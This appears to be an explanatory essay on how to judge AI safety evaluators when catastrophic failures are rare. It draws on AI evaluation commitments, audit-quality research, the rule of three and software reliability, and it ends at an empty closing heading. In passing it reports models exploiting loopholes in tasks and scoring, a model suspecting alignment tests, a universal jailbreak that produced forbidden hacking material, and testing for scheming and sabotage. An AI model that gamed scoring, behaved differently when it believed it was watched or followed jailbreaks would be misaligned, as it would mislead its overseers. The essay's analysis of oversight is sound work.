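# How to tell whether an AI safety evaluator is any good when catastrophic failures are rare

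## What do AI safety evaluators do, and what would make one good?

An AI safety evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators mostly work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They try to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, whether it deceives or works against the people in charge of it, and whether the company's protections would work. Governments, customers and the public then have to decide how far to trust the evaluator's verdict. This is difficult because the catastrophes evaluators try to prevent are so rare that there is almost no later evidence of whether a reassuring verdict was right.

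### Who the evaluators are and what they deliver

The best-known private evaluators are METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, which started in London. Britain has a government evaluator, the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both were first called the "AI Safety Institute", and older documents still use that name. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on testing with all four, and with a smaller firm called Pattern Labs. It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump has since signed an order allowing the federal government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

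Much of this work is capability testing, which checks whether a model can do something significant or dangerous at all. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's ability to work autonomously for long periods, plan laboratory experiments and carry out offensive hacking. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human.

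Capability tests can underestimate or overestimate a model, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of each. When the UK institute raised the budget for a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at the largest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers saw that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting loopholes in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

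Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that in July 2026 Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend) and sabotage. In an earlier test described by OpenAI, Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment or cause the developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, showing little sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of those samples, and none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. This makes it hard to say how well its good behaviour predicts what it would do outside a test. OpenAI's playbook covers capability and safeguard tests in detail but leaves open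 how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and refusals that a company puts around a model, and evaluators test them by trying to get past them. Experts at the UK institute found a single pattern of attack, a "universal jailbreak", that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking material for every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test.

Some evaluators examine a whole company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report once the companies had approved which confidential details it could include. Evaluators also review what OpenAI calls safety cases, documents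 in which a company argues that its own risks are acceptable, and check whether the evidence supports the argument.

### The commitments of autumn 2026

The quality of safety evaluation began to matter more in September 2026, when companies started to offer outside evaluation as a reason for the public to trust them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve AI models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same for his company.

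On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI were at the White House for the signing of a two-page Accord on Super Intelligence (the term that Trump prefers for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment;
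2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. In early December the companies agreed to hire their external auditor by the end of the year, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditor's job is also somewhat unclear. The September text describes an outsider who assesses whether a company's controls work, while the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is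 about hiring one "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls by checking procedures and records without ever testing a model, but could hardly monitor model safety that way.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by reward), including failures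 that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the choice of partners but argues that access "based on what each evaluation needs" falls short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged.

None of these commitments establishes who is qualified to do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define a qualified assessor, independence or a conflict of interest, so two companies could honour the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Krywko likewise found no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. One of Krywko's interviewees, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30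 AI companies, suggests that the audit team should match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. This demand is sensible but hard to meet with so few qualified people. A team that met it could still find very little, because it covers only staffing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt at a standard. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper uses "auditor" for what most people in the field call an evaluator. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so the paper is partly an account of what people in the profession would like it to become.

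Its main tool is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about one particular system. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a fuller examination of the whole company. At AAL-4, the evaluator could rule out significant deception by the company. The authors think neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

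The scale measures how deep an assessment goes, not how good the evaluators are. Two evaluators with identical access at AAL-1 may differ greatly in how much they notice. Brundage and colleagues treat the quality of evaluators as a separate problem and propose, among other things, a body to oversee them.

### Finding a flaw and reporting it

Financial auditing is the field that has studied this second problem longest. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair, and investors who read the opinion cannot see how well the auditor worked. The definition that most later research starts from comes from the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report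 it. In symbols:

P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Suppose an evaluator detects 80% of the serious flaws in the models it examines and reports 70% of those it detects. Its quality in DeAngelo's sense is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Out of 100 serious flaws, it misses 20, finds but doesn't report 24, and reports 56. In this example, perfect reporting would help more than perfect detection, raising the share of flaws reported to 80% rather than 70%. An outsider who sees only the 56 reports can't tell how many flaws the evaluator missed and how many it withheld. Disputes about evaluators' independence are mostly about reporting, while arguments about their access and skill are mostly about detection.

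The definition uses the probability "as the market assesses it" because investors cannot observe the probability itself. DeAngelo argued that they could use an audit firm's size as a proxy, because a firm with many clients has more to lose if someone catches it hiding a breach for one of them.

DeAngelo's first factor is the evaluator's detection rate, the share of the flaws present that the evaluator finds. This measure is very easy to game if used alone. Suppose three evaluators each examine the same 20 models, of which 5 have one serious flaw each and 15 are sound.

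| Evaluator | Flawed models flagged | Sound models flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 4 of 5 | 1 of 15 | 80% | about 7% |
| Flags everything | 5 of 5 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is the false alarm rate, the share of sound cases in which the evaluator reports a serious flaw. The evaluator who flags everything has a perfect detection rate, and also a perfect score on DeAngelo's definition, which covers only cases where a breach exists. Before any evaluation, the odds that a given model is flawed are 5 to 15, or 1 to 3. A warning multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. For the evaluator who flags everything, the multiplier is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3 and the warning is worthless. For the selective evaluator, it is 0.8 divided by one fifteenth,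 or 12, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, and a company could reasonably delay a release. Any score for evaluators therefore needs both rates, which requires testing them on sound cases as well as flawed ones.

### What counts as a miss

A miss is a serious flaw that was present and within the agreed scope but that the evaluator did not find. It would be unfair to blame an evaluator for flaws outside that scope. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, so misbehaviour that arose only in a different run would not be METR's miss. A flaw that the company introduced after the assessment ended would not be one either. This will happen often, because models and the software around them change constantly; Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Within its one run, though, METR sets its own priorities. If it chose to search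 for deception and overlooked sabotage in the same run, that would be a miss.

The same condition also lets an evaluator avoid misses by agreeing to examine very little. Such an evaluator may issue a clean report, an evaluation that declares no serious problem, on a model with large unexamined risks. Desai worries that customers would read such a report as an endorsement of the whole system. Often the evaluator did not choose the narrow scope. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts, rarely public, in which developers can substantially influence what an assessment covers. It seems best to record separately what the evaluator missed within its scope and how much the scope left out. Both records depend on a written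 scope that the parties set before the work begins, because otherwise either side can change the scope after a flaw is found.

### Where the comparison with financial auditing is weak

DeAngelo's two factors carry over to AI without much trouble. The methods that accounting researchers use to estimate them carry over less well.

When a company records revenue too early, a written accounting standard makes that an error, and a second auditor can confirm it. Evaluators of frontier models have no comparable standard. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise, and that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Two competent evaluators could read the same record of a model's behaviour and disagree about whether it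 shows a serious flaw, and nobody could say which of them was wrong.

Unlike a company's ledger, a model can also change depending on who seems to be examining it. Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the models seemed to be talking to. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with people who appeared to work at AI laboratories. An evaluator may therefore do everything properly and still observe behaviour that ordinary users never get.

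The largest difference is how often things go wrong. Companies publish accounts every year, and enough of them later prove to contain errors that researchers can compare one auditor's clients with another's. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and catastrophes are too rare for researchers to compare their evaluators in the same way.

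## Why does a clean record prove so little?

When catastrophes are rare, a clean record is very weak evidence that an evaluator is good. An evaluator's record is how many models it has cleared and whether any of them later caused a catastrophe, and it is clean if none did. We can use simple probability to calculate how weak this evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every model an evaluator clears has the same chance, p, of later causing a catastrophe, and that the cases are independent. The chance that none of n cleared models does so is (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, an evaluator will get through 60 models without a catastrophe only about 0.2% of the time, so 60 clean clearances practically rule out a rate that high. If p is 1%, it will get through them 55% of the time, so the same record is no reason to doubt that rate. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p for which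 a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983, puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. Sixty clearances without a failure therefore still allow a failure rate of about 5%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such clearances. The true rate could be far below 5%, but the record of sixty alone can't establish that.

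Surgeons face the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. AI researchers occasionally report this kind of upper limit too. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed evaluation protocol raised no false alarms in 20 control cases, and the paper reports a false alarm rate of up to 14% rather than zero.

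*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an AI experiment in which the researchers set the failure rate themselves, so they knew it wasn't zero. They set a model's tools to fail at random, at rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, and ran 30 batches of up to 50 trials at each rate. None of the 90 batches had a failure, and at those rates about 88 would be expected to have none.

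The rule also assumes independent cases, which favors evaluators. Successive models from one developer share data and methods, so an evaluator who understands one will probably do well on the next, and a blind spot will carry over too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the standard correction for related test prompts, which is to divide the count by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each related group and ρ is the correlation within it. The correction works equally well for related models. If the 60 models came in six families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 1.9. The 60 clearances would then count as roughly 32 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise from 5% to between 9% and 10%.

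The main objection to the rule of three is that it ignores what people already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives a ceiling of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and an analyst who starts by assuming the new one is probably similar gets a ceiling of 0.11%. The objection is fair, and 3/n may well be too pessimistic for a good evaluator. However, the lower ceiling comes mostly from long experience with the old agent. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier evaluators, so a confident starting assumption about one of them would have to come from something other than its record.

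### Two evaluators with the same clean record

The failure rate of cleared models depends on the models as well as on the evaluator. If developers rarely build dangerous models, a careless evaluator will have a clean record too.

Suppose that one model in 100 has a catastrophic flaw. Evaluator A finds 90% of such flaws and evaluator B finds 50%, a difference that any government relying on them would want to know about. A's chance of a miss on any one model is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and B's is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Their chances of getting through 100 models without a miss are:

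A: 0.999^100 ≈ 90%

B: 0.995^100 ≈ 61%

If an evaluator is equally likely to be as good as A or as poor as B, a record of no misses in 100 models raises the probability that it is the good one from 50% to 60% (odds of 90 to 61). The increase is small partly because there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 models has the flaw, in which case neither evaluator has anything to miss.

This calculation assumes that every miss eventually becomes visible. If only one in ten does, A has a clean record 99% of the time and B 95% of the time, so the odds are about 1.04 to 1 and the record barely helps an observer tell them apart. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take a clean record across about 750 models if every miss became visible, and about 7,500 if one in ten did.

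A visible miss would be much stronger evidence than a clean record. Under the one-in-ten assumption, B is about five times as likely as A to have at least one visible miss among 100 models. But even B would have one only 5% of the time, so an observer usually wouldn't see any.

### Feedback that never arrives

One in ten is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure, but there are several reasons to think much of the feedback goes missing.

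A clean record is least informative about an evaluator's alarms. When an evaluator reports a dangerous flaw and the company withholds or retrains the model, nobody finds out what the original model would have done in the world. Correct and false alarms both end without a catastrophe, so the record can't be used to estimate an evaluator's false alarm rate, and an evaluator who flags every model will have a clean record.

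A long run without false alarms doesn't prove that the next alarm is right either. The newborn daughter of Smith, one of the three statisticians, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affected about one baby in 250,000. Winkler and colleagues calculated that, despite the test's record, the chance that she had it was only about 5%. Using the rule-of-three ceiling as the false alarm rate would have made it 2%. Doctors can examine a child further after a positive result, but a company that retrains a model in response to an alarm has changed the model it would need to examine.

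Harm from a model that the evaluator cleared may come late or never be traced to the model. Someone who used a model to plan an attack has no reason to say so, and investigators may blame stolen passwords or a careless employee. The evaluator's mistake then never enters its record. Some incidents short of a catastrophe do give evaluators feedback, but a clean record doesn't include them.

Developers also replace or change models so often that a rare flaw may not have time to become apparent. Software engineers faced this problem long before frontier models existed.

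### What software engineers learned about testing

In the early 1990s, some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to fail less than once in a billion hours, and that equipment increasingly ran on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify such a low failure rate by testing. If a program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

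Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways round the problem. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from six real programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an earlier experiment with 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers would have to measure these joint failures directly, which again takes far too long. Simply hiring several evaluators may not make AI evaluation reliable either, because they may well miss the same flaws.

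Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, an observer who started with no opinion should give only even odds that it will last another t hours. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more. Fixing a bug largely restarts this count, because the fix may have introduced a worse bug. They also showed that if a method of building software has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If we treat an evaluator as the method, ten successful clearances give 11/12, or about an 8% chance that the next clearance is a mistake.

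Butler and Finelli saw two choices and liked neither. Engineers could accept a reliability requirement low enough to test, or they could give up on measuring reliability by experiment. Butler and Finelli thought engineers choosing between design methods for the most critical software would have to depend on extrapolation or non-experimental reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes to proven products, and separate subsystems for the most safety-critical functions. They also suggested designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed other safety mechanisms as well.

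Frontier models are neither simple nor small changes to proven designs, so most of this advice applies poorly to them. The last suggestion applies best, because a company can add monitoring and limits on access so that a failure the evaluator misses doesn't lead directly to a catastrophe. Combining several kinds of evidence also helps, though Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) illustrates why. An assessor using the paper's method needed to be 99.3% confident in each of the seven elements of a small argument to be 95% confident in the whole argument.

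In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought that their basic message still held, but noted that they had never set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made far longer simulated tests practical. The remaining doubt was increasingly about whether the test set-up and the means of judging its results could be trusted.

AI testing is in much the same position, because running another thousand prompts is cheap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when to stop. Its method sets an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure testers haven't yet seen, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. But test inputs must be drawn from the same mix as real use, or from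 one that differs in a known way. Even with a limit of 1 in 10,000, a system that handles ten million sessions a day could have about a thousand failures of unfamiliar kinds on its first day.

Running a large number of prompts also doesn't help if the test fails to bring out what the model can do, for example because a hacking test allows too few tokens. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Other researchers then gave it better tools and instructions, which raised the figure to 71% on a single attempt. The first team could have repeated its test thousands of times without learning this.

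### When a record does carry information

These limits apply to rare failures. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) replied to the pessimists that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Kaur makes the corresponding argument for AI and calculates when it holds. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. A clean result on 458 independent prompts shifts the odds tenfold towards the lower rate, and several public test sets are that large. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the same shift takes about 46,000 prompts. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than one harmful answer among the 520 would be for the higher rate, but only if the higher rate is above about 1 in 750.

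Each trial in an evaluator's record is a whole model, so there are far fewer trials, and the failure rate has to be much higher for failures to show up. The table gives the chance of a clean record over 100 models for evaluators A and B, and for a third, C, who never finds anything.

| Models with the flaw | Misses that surface | A (finds 90%) | B (finds 50%) | C (finds nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
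| 1% | All | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | One in ten | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | All | 61% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 5% | One in ten | 95% | 78% | 61% |

If 5% of models have the flaw and every miss comes to light, a clean record is good evidence that the evaluator is not B and nearly conclusive evidence that it is not C. But if 1% have the flaw and only one miss in ten comes to light, even C, which does nothing useful, will have a clean record nine times out of ten.

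How much a clean record proves depends on the rate of visible misses, which is the share of models with the flaw, times the share of flaws the evaluator misses, times the share of misses that surface. By the rule of three, a clean record over n models is strong evidence against a visible-miss rate of about 3/n or more, which is 3% for 100 models. Evaluator B, which misses half of flaws, would reach 3% if 6% of models had the flaw and every miss surfaced. If only one miss in ten surfaced, 60% of models would need to have the flaw. Catastrophic flaws are presumably far less common than that. Lesser flaws that regularly come to light might be common enough, and so might flaws that an examiner plants on purpose.

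## Do errors found after a clean report identify weak auditors?

Financial auditors' mistakes come to light often enough for researchers to count them. When a company learns of an error in its published accounts, it issues a correction, known as a restatement. Researchers often treat a restatement as evidence of a weak audit, because the auditor approved accounts that contained an error. A restatement also depends on somebody later noticing the error. A restatement alone doesn't show whether the auditor missed the error or found it and kept quiet, so it reflects both of DeAngelo's factors.

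Audit Analytics' *Financial Restatements Database* uses the industry's two categories of correction. In a serious restatement, or "Big R", the error is so large that the company withdraws its old accounts and publishes new ones. In a minor revision, or "little r", the company corrects the old figures within its current accounts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends* (2024), a US company must announce a serious restatement on a public form called an 8-K, so researchers can find such restatements easily.

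Counts that mix the two kinds of restatement can mislead. The reporter Soyoung Ho, in *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*, cites an industry study in which the total fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022. But Zank (2024) reported that 140 US companies had to reissue their accounts in the first ten months of 2024, a nine-year high. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* puts the 2025 total at 391, the second lowest in 20 years.

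### Do restatements go with bad audits?

To test whether a restatement indicates a bad audit, researchers need audits that they know from other evidence were bad. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) uses 141 enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and 153 shareholder class actions that named an auditor and that no court had dismissed. The violations dated from 1978 to 2016. The researchers read every case and sorted the allegations into 45 kinds of deficiency. In the WorldCom case, for instance, shareholders alleged that the audit firm Arthur Andersen relied largely on managers' word while the company moved about $1.2 billion of reserves directly into income.

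The six most common allegations were that the auditor gathered too little evidence (200 cases), did not take professional care (177), gave the wrong opinion (156), planned and supervised the work badly (126), was not independent of the client (122) and did not understand the client's internal controls (106). Rajgopal and colleagues then tested how well 14 popular proxies for audit quality predicted each allegation. The table gives the main results when all 14 were included in the same model.

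| Proxy | Allegations predicted, out of six | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| The company restated that year's accounts | 6 | More allegations |
| Auditing makes up a high share of the fees the client pays its auditor | 5 | Fewer |
| The auditor leads the client's industry in that city | 5 | Fewer |
| The auditor is one of the largest international firms | 3 | Fewer |
| It is the auditor's first year with the client | 3 | Fewer |
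| Profits differ greatly from cash received (high "accruals") | 1 | More |
| The client made only a small profit | 6 | Fewer, the opposite of what the researchers expected |

Restatements were the only proxy that predicted all six in the expected direction, and Rajgopal and colleagues call them the best of the 14, but they are still a fairly weak signal. The comparison group consisted of company-years in which the SEC or shareholders had pursued managers but not the auditor. This was sensible, because the accounts were suspect in both groups and only the blame on the auditor differed. Companies restated in 54.8% of the 420 company-years in which somebody pursued the auditor, so nearly half of those cases involved accounts that nobody restated. They also restated in 34.0% of the 4,599 comparison years. Within this sample, therefore, somebody had pursued the auditor in only about 13% of the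 years with a restatement, compared with about 6% of those without.

The accusations are an imperfect standard. Almost all the cases ended in settlements, so no court established that the auditors had done what the SEC or the shareholders alleged. The accusers also chose whom to pursue. Rajgopal and colleagues note that the SEC tends to investigate smaller audit firms, while class action lawyers concentrate on the largest. Enforcement also changes with the people in charge, so a fall in penalties doesn't necessarily mean that auditors have improved. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that penalties from another regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), fell by half in 2025 as its leadership changed.

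This evidence may also be circular. A restatement is public proof that accounts were wrong, and a lawyer deciding whether to sue the auditor can use it as evidence. Restatements could then predict accusations even if they were unrelated to how the auditor had worked. Because a restatement should also attract suits against managers, the choice of comparison group reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it. Earlier research is divided on whether the effect exists. Rajgopal and colleagues cite one study in which earnings restatements made shareholders more likely to sue the auditor, and another that found no association.

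The sample also can't be used to estimate what share of bad audits end in a restatement, whatever the comparison group, because lawyers and regulators rarely hear of a careless audit if the accounts happened to be right. We would need that estimate before treating an absence of restatements as a sign of good auditing.

### The case that audits are very accurate

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues do treat it as good news in *The State of Audit Quality*. They define audit quality as how accurately and reliably an audit identifies serious errors for the people who depend on it. They think methods, experience and independence matter only as means to that end. To test whether the people who hire auditors agree, they asked 17 company audit committee members to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. A team's record of correct opinions influenced the choices most, but good communication came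 so close that the difference could have been chance. Five of the 17 picked the more accurate team even when it was worse on all five other qualities.

Doxey and colleagues then measured accuracy across 85,394 company-years from 2005 to 2022. They counted a year's accounts as wrong if the company later announced a serious restatement covering them. The share of wrong accounts was about 8.5% for 2005, fell below 5% by 2007, and was around 1% to 2% in the most recent years. It averaged about 3% over the whole period, which they compare with 5%, a common rule of thumb for how often an auditor may acceptably approve accounts with a serious error. Large companies restated less often, so the recent rate was below 0.5% when Doxey and colleagues weighted companies by market value.

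Doxey and colleagues also estimated what the errors cost investors, by measuring how far each company's shares moved relative to the market in the nine trading days around its announcement. The losses averaged about 0.025% of the market's value per year, or $25 for every $100,000 invested. In the worst year, 2006, they were about five times that. The researchers conclude that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate and that making them slightly better would be worth very little to the market. Of the 20 audit committee members they interviewed, 19 thought audit quality was high.

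The averages are convincing for the period they cover, but that period starts after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom because Doxey and colleagues wanted to assess auditing under the rules that followed. Their loss figures exclude the best-known disasters in modern auditing, and they concede that other failures like Enron may not have come to light yet. An average over 18 fairly calm years is a poor guide to the rare, very large losses that AI evaluators exist to prevent.

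They also discuss a thought experiment that critics use against definitions like theirs. One auditor does no work and signs a standard clean report, while another does a thorough audit and signs the same report. If both clients' accounts happen to be right, both opinions are accurate, and the idle auditor is just cheaper. Doxey and colleagues reply that people object to the idle auditor because it would miss an error if there were one, so their real concern is inaccuracy, which will show up in the auditor's record over time. This reply works only if errors are common and somebody usually finds them. It fails for an AI evaluator that has cleared a few dozen models in a field where flaws are rare, because its record may never show that it did no work.

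Some real auditors come close to the imaginary one. Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud* summarises an SEC order about an audit firm with 369 clients whose filings relied on its work between January 2021 and June 2023. At least 75% of those filings included audits or reviews that broke professional standards. The SEC judged how the firm had worked, so its finding held whether or not a particular client's accounts were wrong.

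### Errors that nobody finds

Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB until July 2025, made the best-known case against judging auditors by restatements. Christina Ho, a member of her board, had argued in September 2024 that the falling number of restatements gave a more hopeful picture than the board's inspections, which had found a deficiency in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023. Williams (2024), in *Our Collective Work to Protect Investors*, called this view too simplistic. Restatements don't include the errors that a good audit catches before publication. A bad audit also leads to no restatement if the client's own staff got the accounts right, or if nobody else finds the error the auditor missed. Williams added that restatements tend to increase when companies change auditors, which suggests that some errors stay hidden until a new firm looks.

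The board's staff later published figures on this point. Between 2005 and 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), about 3% of companies a year announced a serious restatement. Of those companies, 29% had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of companies in general. Combining these averages gives a rough restatement rate for each group:

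Changed auditor: 0.29 × 3% ÷ 0.11 ≈ 7.9%

Kept the same auditor: 0.71 × 3% ÷ 0.89 ≈ 2.4%

A company that had just changed auditor was therefore more than three times as likely to announce a serious restatement. New auditors probably account for some of the difference by finding errors the old ones missed, but the staff's figures don't prove this. They don't record who found each error, and a company may lose its auditor because its accounts are in trouble.

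The end of Arthur Andersen provides a cleaner test, because it forced companies to change auditor whether or not their accounts were in trouble. After Enron's collapse, new auditors, regulators, investors and journalists examined Andersen's former clients much more closely than other companies. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* reports that the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found three times as much detected fraud among those clients as among other companies. If the clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of the fraud, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some.

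Doxey and colleagues accept that some errors go undetected but doubt that there are many. They say that estimates of hidden misreporting vary enormously and depend on strong assumptions, and that the Andersen result may not apply outside its period. When researchers asked executives directly about fraud in their accounts over the past five years, none admitted to any. The same researchers also used an indirect method that hid each person's answer, which gave an estimate of 12.4%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 24%. Doxey and colleagues also cite official reviews that could have exposed hidden errors but seldom did. SEC staff questioned companies' filings in 6,702 company-years, and only 211 restatements seemed to result. PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits in 17 years, which led to 233 restatements.

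These reviews are decent evidence that hidden errors are not widespread, though inspectors mainly check the auditor's work and don't redo the company's accounts. Doxey and colleagues calculate that even if the true error rate were double the visible one, it would stay under 5% in most years. With the Andersen ratio of three to one, the recent rate of 1% to 2% would become 3% to 6%, and the average for the whole period would be about 9%. Most audit opinions would still be right, though not necessarily because of the auditors.

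Even a change in the number of restatements is hard to interpret. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sees improvement in audit quality* reports that in December 2024, when serious restatements had reached their nine-year high, Williams attributed the rise to worse audits in earlier years. She may have been right, but by the argument she had made two months earlier, the number would also rise if auditors had become better at finding their predecessors' mistakes.

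### Three unknowns in one number

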